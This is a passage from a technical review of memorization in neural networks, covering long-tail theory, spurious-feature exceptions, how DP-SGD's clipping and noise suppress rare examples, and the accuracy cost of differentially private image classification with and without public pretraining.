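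Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures generalization rather than memorization, because it depends on whether a network can predict an example from the rest of the data. Two nearly identical photographs that differ from everything else would both score low, even if the network had memorized both. When Becker and colleagues recomputed the score on CIFAR-100 with a different network, its correlation with their own measure, which is based on predicting random labels, was only 0.08. Repeated estimates of their measure for the same images had a correlation of about 0.9, so it was not just noise.

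The objection is correct about what a network stores, which matters more for privacy than for accuracy. Feldman's argument concerns labels that a learner cannot predict from other examples, and those labels receive high scores. If a network can predict the label of each of two photographs from the other, removing one reduces accuracy only slightly. Removing examples one at a time can still miss a benefit that the two provide together.

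### Combining memorized features

Feldman and Zhang looked for the benefit of a memorized example in test images of the same class. Zhou and colleagues study a benefit that such a search would miss, which comes from combining what a model memorized from different examples. In their linear model, a label is a weighted sum of a few common and rare features. Feature *i* appears with probability proportional to *i*^(−α), so a larger α means a thinner tail. Each present feature has the value 1 or −1, chosen at random.

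Without noise, the learner can recover the weights in two steps:

1. Many examples contain only common features. Together they determine the weights of all the common features.
2. Some examples contain common features and a single rare one. Subtracting the common part from the label gives the rare feature's weight.

If the common features in an example add up to 4 and its label is 7, a rare feature with value 1 must have weight 3. This step fails when an example contains two rare features that appear nowhere else, because the label gives only their combined contribution. The proof therefore assumes that such examples are uncommon. It requires α above 1 without noise and above 2 with noise, so it narrowly excludes a Zipf distribution, where α = 1. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, Zhou and colleagues found larger errors at α = 1, as expected. Memorization can still help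 when α = 1, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

In the experiments with sums of three images, ten handwritten characters, each with its own numerical value, appeared only once in training. The table shows the loss on new examples that combine two of these characters, for four versions of the network, with and without strong weight decay.

| How the network handles the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
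|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combines them with one layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then combines them with two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The network that took in all three images together also fitted its training data almost perfectly, so memorizing the examples was not enough without a structure that could reuse the parts.

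The results for weight decay are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues label that column "no memorization", but if the loss is squared error and the ten characters have the values 0 to 9, a network that had learned nothing about the characters would have a loss of at least about 15. Losses between 0.64 and 2.87 imply that the networks retained a good deal about images they had seen once. Strong weight decay may also have made them worse at the task in general. The test also used the same ten character images as the training set, so it shows that networks can reuse stored values in new combinations, but not that they would recognize another drawing of the same character.

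### Memorizing exceptions to a misleading pattern

Memorization can also lower accuracy when the training data contain a pattern that fails on new data. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe this with an example of three kinds of feature:

- A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, determines the label.
- A spurious feature, such as the background, agrees with the label in most training examples but is unrelated to it in the test data.
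- Example-specific features are random details that differ from one photograph to the next.

In the first simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is easier to learn than the core feature. A network therefore starts by classifying birds by their background and misclassifies the other 10%. If the examples have no example-specific features, the network can fit these exceptions only by learning the shape of the bird, and it then does well on new data. If they do have such features, it can memorize the exceptions instead. This reduces its training error to zero, leaving no error that learning the shape would reduce.

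Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with a very weak penalty on its weights, as the number of examples grows. The classifier's accuracy on new data approaches 100% when there are no example-specific features. If there are enough of these features and the spurious feature is easy enough to learn, the classifier fits all the training data but predicts new labels from the background alone. The background agrees with the label only half the time in the test data, so the classifier's accuracy there is 50%, no better than guessing.

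This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. The theorem also requires memorization only for labels that a learner cannot predict from other examples. Here the bird's shape would predict the exceptions, so memorizing them takes the place of learning a better rule.

To counter this, Bayat and colleagues developed memorization-aware training. Two networks train on separate halves of the data, and each predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. Both networks tend to rely on the spurious feature. The method then corrects the predicted probabilities for systematic errors and adds their logarithms to the final network's outputs during training. This lowers the loss on examples whose held-out predictions were right and raises it on examples whose predictions were wrong, so the final network learns more from the exceptions.

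The experiments tested the method on four datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show a bird on its usual background. The other three tasks are recognizing blond hair (where gender is the spurious feature), judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting toxic comments. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Group labels were available for choosing among trained models but not for training them.

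| Dataset | Standard training, average / worst group | Memorization-aware training, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose on all four datasets, by 43 points on CelebA. Average accuracy fell on three of them, by 3 to 7 points. The standard networks combined a shortcut with memorized exceptions, and whether that counts as a failure therefore depends partly on whether average or worst-group accuracy matters more.

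Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds, using an approximation that avoids retraining without each example. Under standard training, birds on unusual backgrounds had higher scores than birds on usual backgrounds. Under the new method, scores were lower overall and similar for both groups. These results fit their explanation but do not show that less memorization caused the better accuracy. The method does not directly prevent memorization. A network that has learned from other photographs to recognize waterbirds by their shape can predict the label of a waterbird on land without training on that example, which lowers the example's memorization score.

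## How differentially private training weakens rare examples

Differentially private training keeps every example in the training set but limits the influence of each. The standard method, DP-SGD, applies the same rule to all examples and adds random noise. This noise can be larger than what the model learns from a singleton, while common patterns remain easily detectable.

### The algorithm

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An example's gradient is a vector, with one entry per parameter, that points in the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest, and the algorithm moves the parameters the other way. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version its usual form. Each step works as follows:

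1. Pick a random batch that includes each of the *n* training examples with probability *q*.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most *C*, by replacing *g* with *g*/max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*). Longer gradients keep their direction, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
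6. Divide by the expected batch size, *qn*, and move the parameters a small distance against the result.

A procedure called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total privacy budget spent over all steps.

Because of clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most *C*, and the noise is large enough to mask a change of that size. Adding noise only once, to the finished model, would ruin it. Abadi and colleagues point out that there is generally no useful limit on how much one example can change a trained network, so the noise would have to cover the worst case.

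The privacy accounting determines how much noise a given budget requires. The accountant that Abadi and colleagues developed gives a tighter bound on ε for the same training run. With *q* = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gives about 9.34.

Clipping affects unusual examples most. Late in training, a pigeon that the network already labels correctly might have a gradient of length 0.1*C*, and a nightjar that it still gets wrong might have one of length 10*C*. Clipping shortens the nightjar's gradient to *C*, which reduces its influence on the update from that of 100 such pigeons to that of ten.

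### One nightjar against the noise

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 photographs, the sampling rate is 1%, and training takes 2,000 steps with σ = 1. The nightjar photograph appears in about 20 batches, so it adds at most 20*C* in the direction of its gradient. The algorithm adds noise in that direction at every step. Because the noise is independent across steps, it partly cancels, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, to √2,000 · *C* ≈ 45*C*. The batch size and the learning rate scale both quantities equally, so they do not affect the comparison.

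| Similar examples in the training set | Largest total contribution | Contribution divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20*C* | 0.45 |
| 10 | 200*C* | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2,000*C* | 45 |
| 10,000 | 200,000*C* | 4,500 |

A ratio of 0.45 allows little label memorization. Suppose the network labels the nightjar "bird" whenever its parameters have moved past some threshold in this direction. Training on the photograph can then raise the chance of a correct label by at most about 0.18, wherever the threshold lies. Training on ten similar photographs can raise it by up to 0.97. By a standard accounting method, the run has ε of about 3.6 at δ = 10⁻⁷. That guarantee alone would permit a memorization score of about 0.95, so in this simplified picture DP-SGD limits memorization much more than its guarantee requires.

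Over *T* steps, the singleton's ratio is *qTC*/(σ*C*√*T*) = *q*√*T*/σ. In the range that the theorem of Abadi and colleagues covers, the ε it guarantees is proportional to this ratio for a fixed δ. An engineer who changes the sampling rate, the noise or the number of steps to make the nightjar stand out more therefore weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

More data helps patterns that recur, but not a photograph that remains the only one of its kind. If the training set grows tenfold and *q*, *T* and σ stay the same, a pattern found in 0.01% of photographs has ten times as many examples, so its ratio rises tenfold. The unique photograph's ratio stays at 0.45.

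The calculation assumes that the nightjar's gradient always points in the same direction and has length *C*, that the learning rate is constant, and that no other example's gradient has a component in that direction. In real training, the direction changes as the network does, so the nightjar's contributions add up to less. Other examples may strengthen or weaken the effect. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of common patterns. When noise moves the network away from what it has learned about pigeons, the gradients of many pigeons grow and move it back at the next step. The nightjar appears in only one batch in a hundred, so its gradient can seldom correct for the noise.

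*Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) trained a network on 50,000 examples of random noise, which it could fit only by memorizing them. Training lasted 60 epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 128 and σ = 0.7225 in each layer, for a total ε of 20. By the calculation above, an example's contribution within a layer is at most about half the noise. DP-SGD prevented the network from memorizing the examples, but a network trained with the same settings on real photographs learned to classify them with only a small loss of accuracy.

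The calculation can also overestimate how much similar examples contribute together. In the example above, 50 similar photographs would contribute 22 times as much as the noise. However, a network in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) could not learn a class of handwritten digits from 50 images at ε below 10. Drawings of the same digit differ, so their gradients do not point in exactly the same direction and add up to less than they would if they did.

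### Noise patterns in a two-layer network

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed direction and analyse the training of a two-layer convolutional network with *m* filters for each class. As in Xu and Chen's model, every example combines a signal *u* shared by its class with its own noise pattern ξ, drawn from a distribution that depends on the class. Memorized patterns can therefore help with new examples.

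Their measure of memorization is how strongly a filter for the correct class responds to a training example's noise pattern. They prove that after enough steps, with high probability and up to constant factors on each term, this response is at least

Σₜ ηΛ(1 − *p*ₜ)‖ξ‖²/(*n*√*m*) − ησₙ‖*A*‖.

Here η is the learning rate, *p*ₜ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label at step *t*, σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each update, and ‖*A*‖ is the typical size of the class's noise patterns. The clipping factor Λ is *C*/(‖*u*‖ + ‖*A*‖). An example adds to the response for as long as the network is unsure of its label. Clipping reduces each addition by the factor Λ, and the noise reduces the total. (As printed, the noise term does not grow with the number of steps, although independent noise accumulates in proportion to √*T*.)

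This is a lower bound, so it shows only that clipping and noise reduce the memorization that the proof can guarantee. Evidence that they reduce memorization itself comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data with a weak signal. Without differential privacy, the network's responses to the signal and to the noise patterns were of similar size. With DP-SGD, the response to the noise patterns was much lower than the response to the signal, and was even negative.

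A second theorem bounds the error on new examples, both for a whole class and for its tail. For each class that the network could confuse with the right one, the bound contains a term of the form exp(−*c* · ((strength − noise)/spread)²), where strength and noise are the quantities in the table. *n*ₖ is the number of training examples in the class, *d* is the number of dimensions, and *L* measures how extreme the tail is. F and op denote two ways of measuring the size of a matrix.

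| | Whole class | Tail of the class |
|---|---|---|
| What the network uses | The shared signal | Memorized noise patterns |
| Strength | *n*ₖΛ‖*u*‖² | *L*√*n*ₖ · Λ‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖_F |
| Reduction by privacy noise | *n*σₙ‖*u*‖, times a constant | *n*σₙ√(*d* + *L*²) · ‖*A*‖_op |

The signal's strength grows with the number of examples, but the memorized patterns' strength grows only with the square root of that number. If *u* and *A* are of similar size, privacy noise also reduces the tail's strength by about √*d* times as much as the signal's, or about 32 times for the synthetic data, which has 1,000 dimensions. However, both results are upper bounds on the error, and a higher bound for the tail does not prove that the error there is higher. The claim that private training harms the tail more therefore depends on the experiments.

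The synthetic experiments used five classes with 100 training examples each, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the signal from 0 to 3.8 and how distinctive each class's noise patterns were. Private networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones when the signal was strong. When it was weak, ordinary networks could still do well if the noise patterns were distinctive enough, but private networks did much worse however distinctive the patterns were.

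At the same budget, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) for 20 epochs with a clipping threshold of 1. They ranked test images by how unusual they were, measured by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the most unusual ones. The theory does not fully cover these runs because it assumes that each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, while the experiments used batches of 256 from sets of 50,000 or more.

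The theorem and the image experiments define the tail differently. In the theorem, the tail consists of examples whose noise patterns produce an unusually strong response in a network trained without privacy. This definition favours ordinary training because it selects the data on which that network's memorization works best. A second network trained without privacy might also do somewhat worse on those examples. The image experiments avoid this problem by ranking images by variation. But an image can be unusual without being a singleton, and the experiments did not measure whether a network had to memorize any particular label to classify these images.

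The harm in this theory also depends on noise patterns that carry information about the class. For uninformative noise, *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies conditions under which ordinary training may memorize the noise and private training does not. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) shows that private training can even be more accurate than ordinary training in this setting if the signal is strong enough.

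### The examples that private models miss

Researchers knew before the long-tail theory that private models tend to fail on atypical examples. Feldman writes that attempts to understand which examples these models misclassify partly inspired the theory. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) provided some of the evidence in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They trained networks with DP-SGD at a range of privacy budgets (ε). For each image, they recorded the smallest ε at which it was classified correctly and at least 90% of the less private networks also got it right. Images that needed a large ε were mostly atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

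Odd images are also difficult for ordinary networks, so this ranking alone does not show that private training causes the difficulty. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared it with four other rankings, including one based on how much ordinary networks agree about an image. They looked for images in the lowest quarter of the private ranking but the upper half of the others. In MNIST, these included all the handwritten 1s with serifs, the short strokes at the ends of the digit. Such 1s are uncommon but easy for ordinary networks, so private training seems to cause the difficulty in this case.

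Another group contained images that ordinary networks classify confidently but that ranked low for private networks and lay close to the boundary between classes. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, these included "shirts" that look like dresses. Carlini and colleagues call such images memorized exceptions, because a network can be confident about their labels only if it has memorized them. Private training therefore loses both the serif 1s, which help with new data, and examples whose labels may be misleading, and a drop in overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two losses.

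### A minimum amount of noise

How much noise does DP-SGD need? Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive a minimum for one epoch in which the algorithm shuffles the data and uses each example in exactly one of *M* steps. They prove that either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln *M*),

or an attacker can do much better than guessing at whether a given example was in the training set.

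The proof assumes the standard worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update and may know all the other examples. After subtracting what is already known, the attacker has *M* numbers, one per step. They are random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but if the target was in the training set, one of them is higher by 1/σ. The largest of *M* pure noise values is typically around √(2 ln *M*) or a little less. If 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln *M*), the attacker can guess that the target was in the training set whenever the largest number exceeds 1/σ. This test finds at least half of the members, with a false-positive rate of at most 1/√(4π ln *M*).

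For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, *M* is 390, the minimum σ is 0.29 and the false-positive rate is at most 12%. The minimum σ falls very slowly as the dataset grows, and is still about 0.17 for 5.8 billion images with batches of 256. A similar result, with a weaker constant, holds when each batch is an independent random sample.

The theorem does not limit accuracy, so Ertan and van Dijk measured the accuracy lost at the minimum noise level. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after training ResNet-18, a standard image network, for ten epochs. The last column compares the length of the whole noise vector with the maximum possible length of the batch's summed gradients, assuming about 11 million parameters.

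| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Noise length / largest gradient sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 80.1% | 40.4% | 7.5 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 2.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 0.4 |

The minimum σ is far too small for a good privacy guarantee. With batches of 128, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 103.7 after ten. A guarantee that weak permits almost any amount of memorization, so the definition of differential privacy cannot explain the 40-point fall in accuracy. With batches of 512, private accuracy was 19 points higher even though σ was slightly larger, because more gradients were summed before the noise was added. The networks with the largest batches did poorly even without privacy, since they took few steps in ten epochs.

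Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other settings for ordinary training and adjusted only the clipping threshold for DP-SGD. They did not intend these runs to reach the best possible accuracy. They attribute the limit in their theorem to the assumed attacker rather than to the algorithm. Someone who receives only the finished model never sees the individual updates, but the standard analysis does not count hiding them as added protection.

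### The algorithm's share of the loss

At small ε, differential privacy itself rules out high accuracy on singletons. At larger ε, more of the loss can come from how DP-SGD trains. In *DeMem* (2024), DP-SGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.14% to 54.13% with a noise multiplier of only 0.05, which is so low that the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. Much of the loss was on examples with low scores on Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorization, which a network can learn from the rest of the data. Rare examples therefore do not explain all of the accuracy that DP-SGD loses.

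DP-SGD can also prevent more memorization than its privacy budget requires. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) tested this on the 500 CIFAR-100 examples with the highest scores in Feldman and Zhang's experiment. The study trained 240 private networks, 40 at each of six values of ε from 1 to 50, and gave each a random half of the 500 examples. The average memorization scores were far below the paper's theoretical limit.

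Part of that gap arises because Gaussian noise protects examples more than the (ε, δ) guarantee requires. When every example takes part in every step, the noise needed for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits accuracy on singletons with 100 equally likely labels to about 25%, while the guarantee alone would allow almost 100%. A different private algorithm might achieve higher accuracy under the same guarantee.

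How well a private model learns rare classes also depends on how the algorithm uses the noisy gradients. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) compares several methods that add the same amount of noise per step. Plain private gradient descent uses one learning rate for all parameters. A rare class contributes few gradients, so the parameters for that class change slowly, and raising the learning rate would make training unstable for common classes. Clipping does not solve this, because it limits the size of each example's gradient but not the number of examples whose gradients point in the same direction.

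Adam, a widely used training method, addresses the problem by taking larger steps for parameters whose gradients have been small. In private training, the noise makes all gradients look similarly large, so Adam loses most of this advantage. A corrected version, DP-AdamBC, subtracts the known variance of the noise from its estimate of gradient size. This correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses no further information about the data.

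Tang and colleagues tested these methods on synthetic data with 255 classes of very different sizes. The inputs were random and unrelated to the labels, so a model could fit the labels of rare classes only by memorizing them. Plain private gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy on the largest class, which had 1,024 examples, and 0% on classes with 128 examples. DP-AdamBC reached 87.5% on the largest class and 47% on the classes with 128 examples. On the smallest classes, with eight examples each, DP-AdamBC fitted 9.5% of the labels, and plain private gradient descent fitted about 0.5%. Each method trained until its loss stopped falling, so the methods may have used different total privacy budgets.

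## The accuracy cost in image classification and what reduces it

On standard image benchmarks, networks trained with differential privacy are 2 to almost 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. The difference depends on the privacy budget (ε) and the amount of data, but most of all on what the network has learned about images before private training starts. The stated values of ε are also slightly too low. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, point out that most papers try many training settings on the same private data and report the best, without counting this search in ε.

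### Early results and hand-crafted features

Researchers first tested private networks on small collections of simple images. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, when ordinary networks reached about 99%. Feldman quotes 2017 results from Papernot and colleagues, whose method adds noise to the votes of many networks trained on separate parts of the data. Their models reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. Feldman does not give the privacy budgets, so these losses can't be matched to a particular privacy guarantee.

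CIFAR-10 was much harder. The best private network in Tramèr and Boneh's survey of earlier work reached 66.2% accuracy, at ε = 7.53 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They did better with ScatterNet, a fixed sequence of filters that respond to edges and textures at several angles and scales. The filters are not trained on data, so they use none of the privacy budget. A linear classifier trained privately on their output reached 67.0% at ε = 3 and the same δ, against 71.1% without privacy. A small network on top of the filters reached 69.3%. On MNIST, the linear classifier reached 98.5% at ε = 2, against 99.3% without privacy.

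The linear classifier has more trainable parameters than the networks it beat, so its advantage can't come from receiving less noise in total. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the advantage to faster learning. Private training works best with small steps, and the privacy budget limits how many it can take. Good features let a model learn more in the same number of small steps, even when training isn't private.

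They also measured how much private data would make up for the lack of good features. Using 500,000 extra labelled images from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from, they found that networks learning from raw pixels needed about ten times as much data to beat the fixed filters. More data helps because it puts more examples into each subpopulation. A subpopulation with 3 images among 50,000 would have about 33 among 550,000, so what its images have in common stands out more from the noise.

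### Larger batches, augmentation and bigger networks

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their network, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, exceeds 95% when trained without privacy. To find out what helped, they started from a simple version and added one change at a time, keeping the privacy budget fixed. They trained on 45,000 images and held back 5,000.

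| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-back images |
|---|---|---|
| None (batches of 256) | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Group normalization | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| 16 augmented copies of each image | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Averaging parameters over training steps | 81.5% | 79.7% |

The largest accuracy gain comes from replacing batch normalization with group normalization. Ordinary image networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal values using statistics of the whole batch. This lets one image affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits its influence. Group normalization avoids this problem by rescaling each image's values using that image alone.

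Larger batches help because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and then divides the sum by the batch size. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Going from 256 to 4,096 images per batch makes each image 16 times as likely to take part in a step, so the noise multiplier σ has to rise from 0.88 to 2.49, but the noise in the average gradient still falls by a factor of 5.7. The average gradient also became about five times longer, and the ratio of its length to the noise rose from 0.06 to 1.75. On CIFAR-100, where the gradient did not grow, the ratio rose only from 0.05 to 0.20.

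A rare photograph gains much less from larger batches. If both runs make the same number of passes through the data, the most an image can contribute over the whole run stays the same. With a sixteenth as many steps and a σ 2.8 times as large, the accumulated noise falls by a factor of only 1.4. Common patterns gain by the same factor over a whole run, so the main benefit of large batches is probably that each step moves the network in a more reliable direction.

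Augmentation means training on altered copies of an image, such as crops and mirror images. Ordinary training uses one random copy at a time, but doing this in private training made networks less accurate, probably because it makes the gradients vary more. De and colleagues instead average the gradients of 16 copies of each image before clipping. Each image still contributes a single vector of length at most *C*, so the privacy guarantee does not change, and the averaged gradient depends less on how any one copy was cropped or flipped.

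De and colleagues found that a 40-layer network trained with privacy was more accurate than a 16-layer one at every ε they tested from 2 to 8, and slightly less accurate at ε = 1, the strictest budget. Many researchers had expected small networks to do best under privacy, because the noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows.

Average label memorization equals test error minus training error. The private network in the last row of the table did only 1.8 points better on training images than on held-back ones, so its average was about 0.02. For an ordinary network with over 95% test accuracy, the average is below about 0.05. The two averages differ by at most 0.03, while the test accuracies differ by about 14 points, so failing to memorize single labels can hardly explain most of the loss on CIFAR-10. Private training also lowers accuracy on subpopulations with a handful of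 examples, whose memorization scores are low, and this may explain some of the rest. But the private network mislabelled almost a fifth of the images it had trained on, and an ordinary network can predict most of those labels without having seen them.

### Training from scratch since 2022

Progress without public data has been slower since then. Soon after De and colleagues' results, Klause and colleagues added another form of normalization and reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, De and colleagues had reached 32.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives 39.39% as the best result at ε = 8, just above an earlier 39.2%. The best network trained on ImageNet alone without privacy reached at least 86.7%, but it also has a stronger design than the private ones, so the 47-point gap overstates how much accuracy is lost to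 privacy. In late 2025, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) still listed 39.2% as the state of the art and reported a slightly lower result of its own.

Several recent methods try to remove noise from the gradients after DP-SGD has added it. *DiSK* (2024) smooths successive gradients with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of De and colleagues' updated code from 33.56% to 36.89%. Shanmugam and colleagues use the fact that a layer's gradient lies mostly in a few directions, while the noise spreads evenly over all directions. Their best combination of methods reached 50.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, compared with the 73.5% that De and colleagues had reached at the same ε. The method therefore improved on a weak baseline and may add less to a strong one. Such filters use only gradients that already contain the noise, so they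 cannot recover more about a singleton than the privacy guarantee permits.

Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, 88.17% at ε = 4 and 82.96% at ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Their guarantee protects only the images and treats the labels as public, so these results are not comparable with the others. The method adds noise to the network's output probabilities during training. This may not fully protect the images, because each parameter update also depends on the image through the earlier layers, where the method adds no noise. Mistakes in privacy proofs are easy to make. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, set up a public ranking of private classifiers and list every result as unverified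 until someone has reproduced it and checked the proof.

### Public pretraining and predictable labels

Public pretraining removes most of the measured accuracy loss. The network trains first without privacy on images treated as public, then privately on the sensitive collection. With ImageNet as the public data, De and colleagues reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.8% from scratch. They also treated ImageNet as the sensitive collection and pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal set of 4 billion labelled images. The table compares results with and without pretraining, and its pretrained CIFAR-10 figures are for a small network in *DP-MicroAdam*'s comparison of private methods.

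| Sensitive data | Pretraining data | ε | δ | Private accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 10⁻⁵ | 81.4% | over 95% (same design) |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 8 | 10⁻⁵ | 93.75% | 97.2% (same network) |
| ImageNet | None | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 32.4% | at least 86.7% (best design) |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 86.7% | 88.5% (same network) |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.6% | 88.5% (same network) |
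| Places-365 (scenes) | JFT-300M | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.1% | 57.0% (same network) |

Private training at ε = 0.1 cannot give any ImageNet label a memorization score above about 0.05. If the labels were unpredictable, a private network could correctly classify only about one in 900 singletons. An accuracy of 77.6% under this guarantee therefore cannot come from memorized ImageNet labels.

The long-tail theory allows for this, because pretraining can make labels predictable that a network would otherwise have to memorize. In the ImageNet runs with pretraining, private training adjusted only the last layer. The earlier layers had already learned to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar objects. If the sleeping nightjar's list resembles those of other birds, private training only has to learn which lists mean "bird", and it can learn that from thousands of photographs.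 The nightjar is then no longer a subpopulation of its own. These lists help less when the label itself is arbitrary. A network may recognize that two photographs show the same rare species, but it still has to learn the species' name, and private training cannot reliably learn that from a single example.

### Why private training may need public data

Pretraining also helps ordinary training, but often much less than it helps private training. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, suggest that the difference comes from the shape of the loss. In their account, the loss landscape has many basins, some deeper than others, and training must first reach a good basin and then find the lowest point within it. Reaching a good basin is the harder stage to do privately, because the gradient that points to it is weak and the noise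 added for privacy can overwhelm it.

They prove that such problems exist by constructing one with a size parameter *p*. For *p* = 100, the learner has 100 public and 10,000 private examples. To reach the right basin, it must estimate an average in 100 million dimensions. Ignoring constants and with ε = 1, a private estimate has a squared error of order (number of dimensions)/*n*², which is 1 here, too large to be useful. The 100 public examples give an error of about 1/100, because without privacy noise the error does not depend on the number of dimensions. Within the basin, the learner must estimate a second average, in only 100 dimensions, but errors there count 100 times as much. The public examples are too few for this, while the 10,000 private ones bring the loss to within about 1/100 of the minimum, so the learner needs both sets. A second theorem shows the same when the public data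 come from a different source, however many public examples there are.

"Necessary" here depends on the amount of data, since Ganesh and colleagues note that a large enough private dataset would also solve the first problem. The construction contains no rare subpopulations, and private training fails on it because the noise spreads over so many dimensions. A large benefit from pretraining is therefore not in itself evidence for the long-tail explanation.

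Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the two-stage picture. They treated 2,000 images as public and made 200 training passes over them, some before private training and the rest after it. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came first. In another test, which used no public data, they lowered the noise in either the first or the last pass. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with lower noise in the first pass and 52.0% with lower noise in the last. At ε = 1, the difference was 0.4 points. These results show that early training is more sensitive to noise, but they would look the same if early training built general features and there were no separate basins to choose between.

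### The dispute over public pretraining

Tramèr, who had shown with Boneh that unlabelled ImageNet images could raise private accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.7% at ε = 2, later became one of the main critics of the approach. Tramèr and colleagues object to calling models "private" when they are built on data from the web. People post information for one purpose and do not expect a model to repeat it elsewhere, and some material reaches the web without their knowledge. For example, they note that the language model GPT-2 can reproduce a man's phone number because it appeared in an online document. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as privacy-preserving, yet the model could still reveal his number. They also point out that the largest pretrained models do not fit on users' own devices, so users have to send their private data to a company's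 servers.

Those who rely on pretraining accept much of this. De and colleagues acknowledge that it may create privacy risks if the pretraining data contain sensitive material. Ganesh and colleagues agree with all of the concerns, but answer that some tasks cannot reach good accuracy privately without public data. They add that a small public set could come from users who have consented. The 2023 survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* argues that public data can help even when they are unlabeled or come from a different source than the sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues themselves suggest pretraining on carefully curated or consented data, and call it an open question whether this would work as well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which data should count as public.

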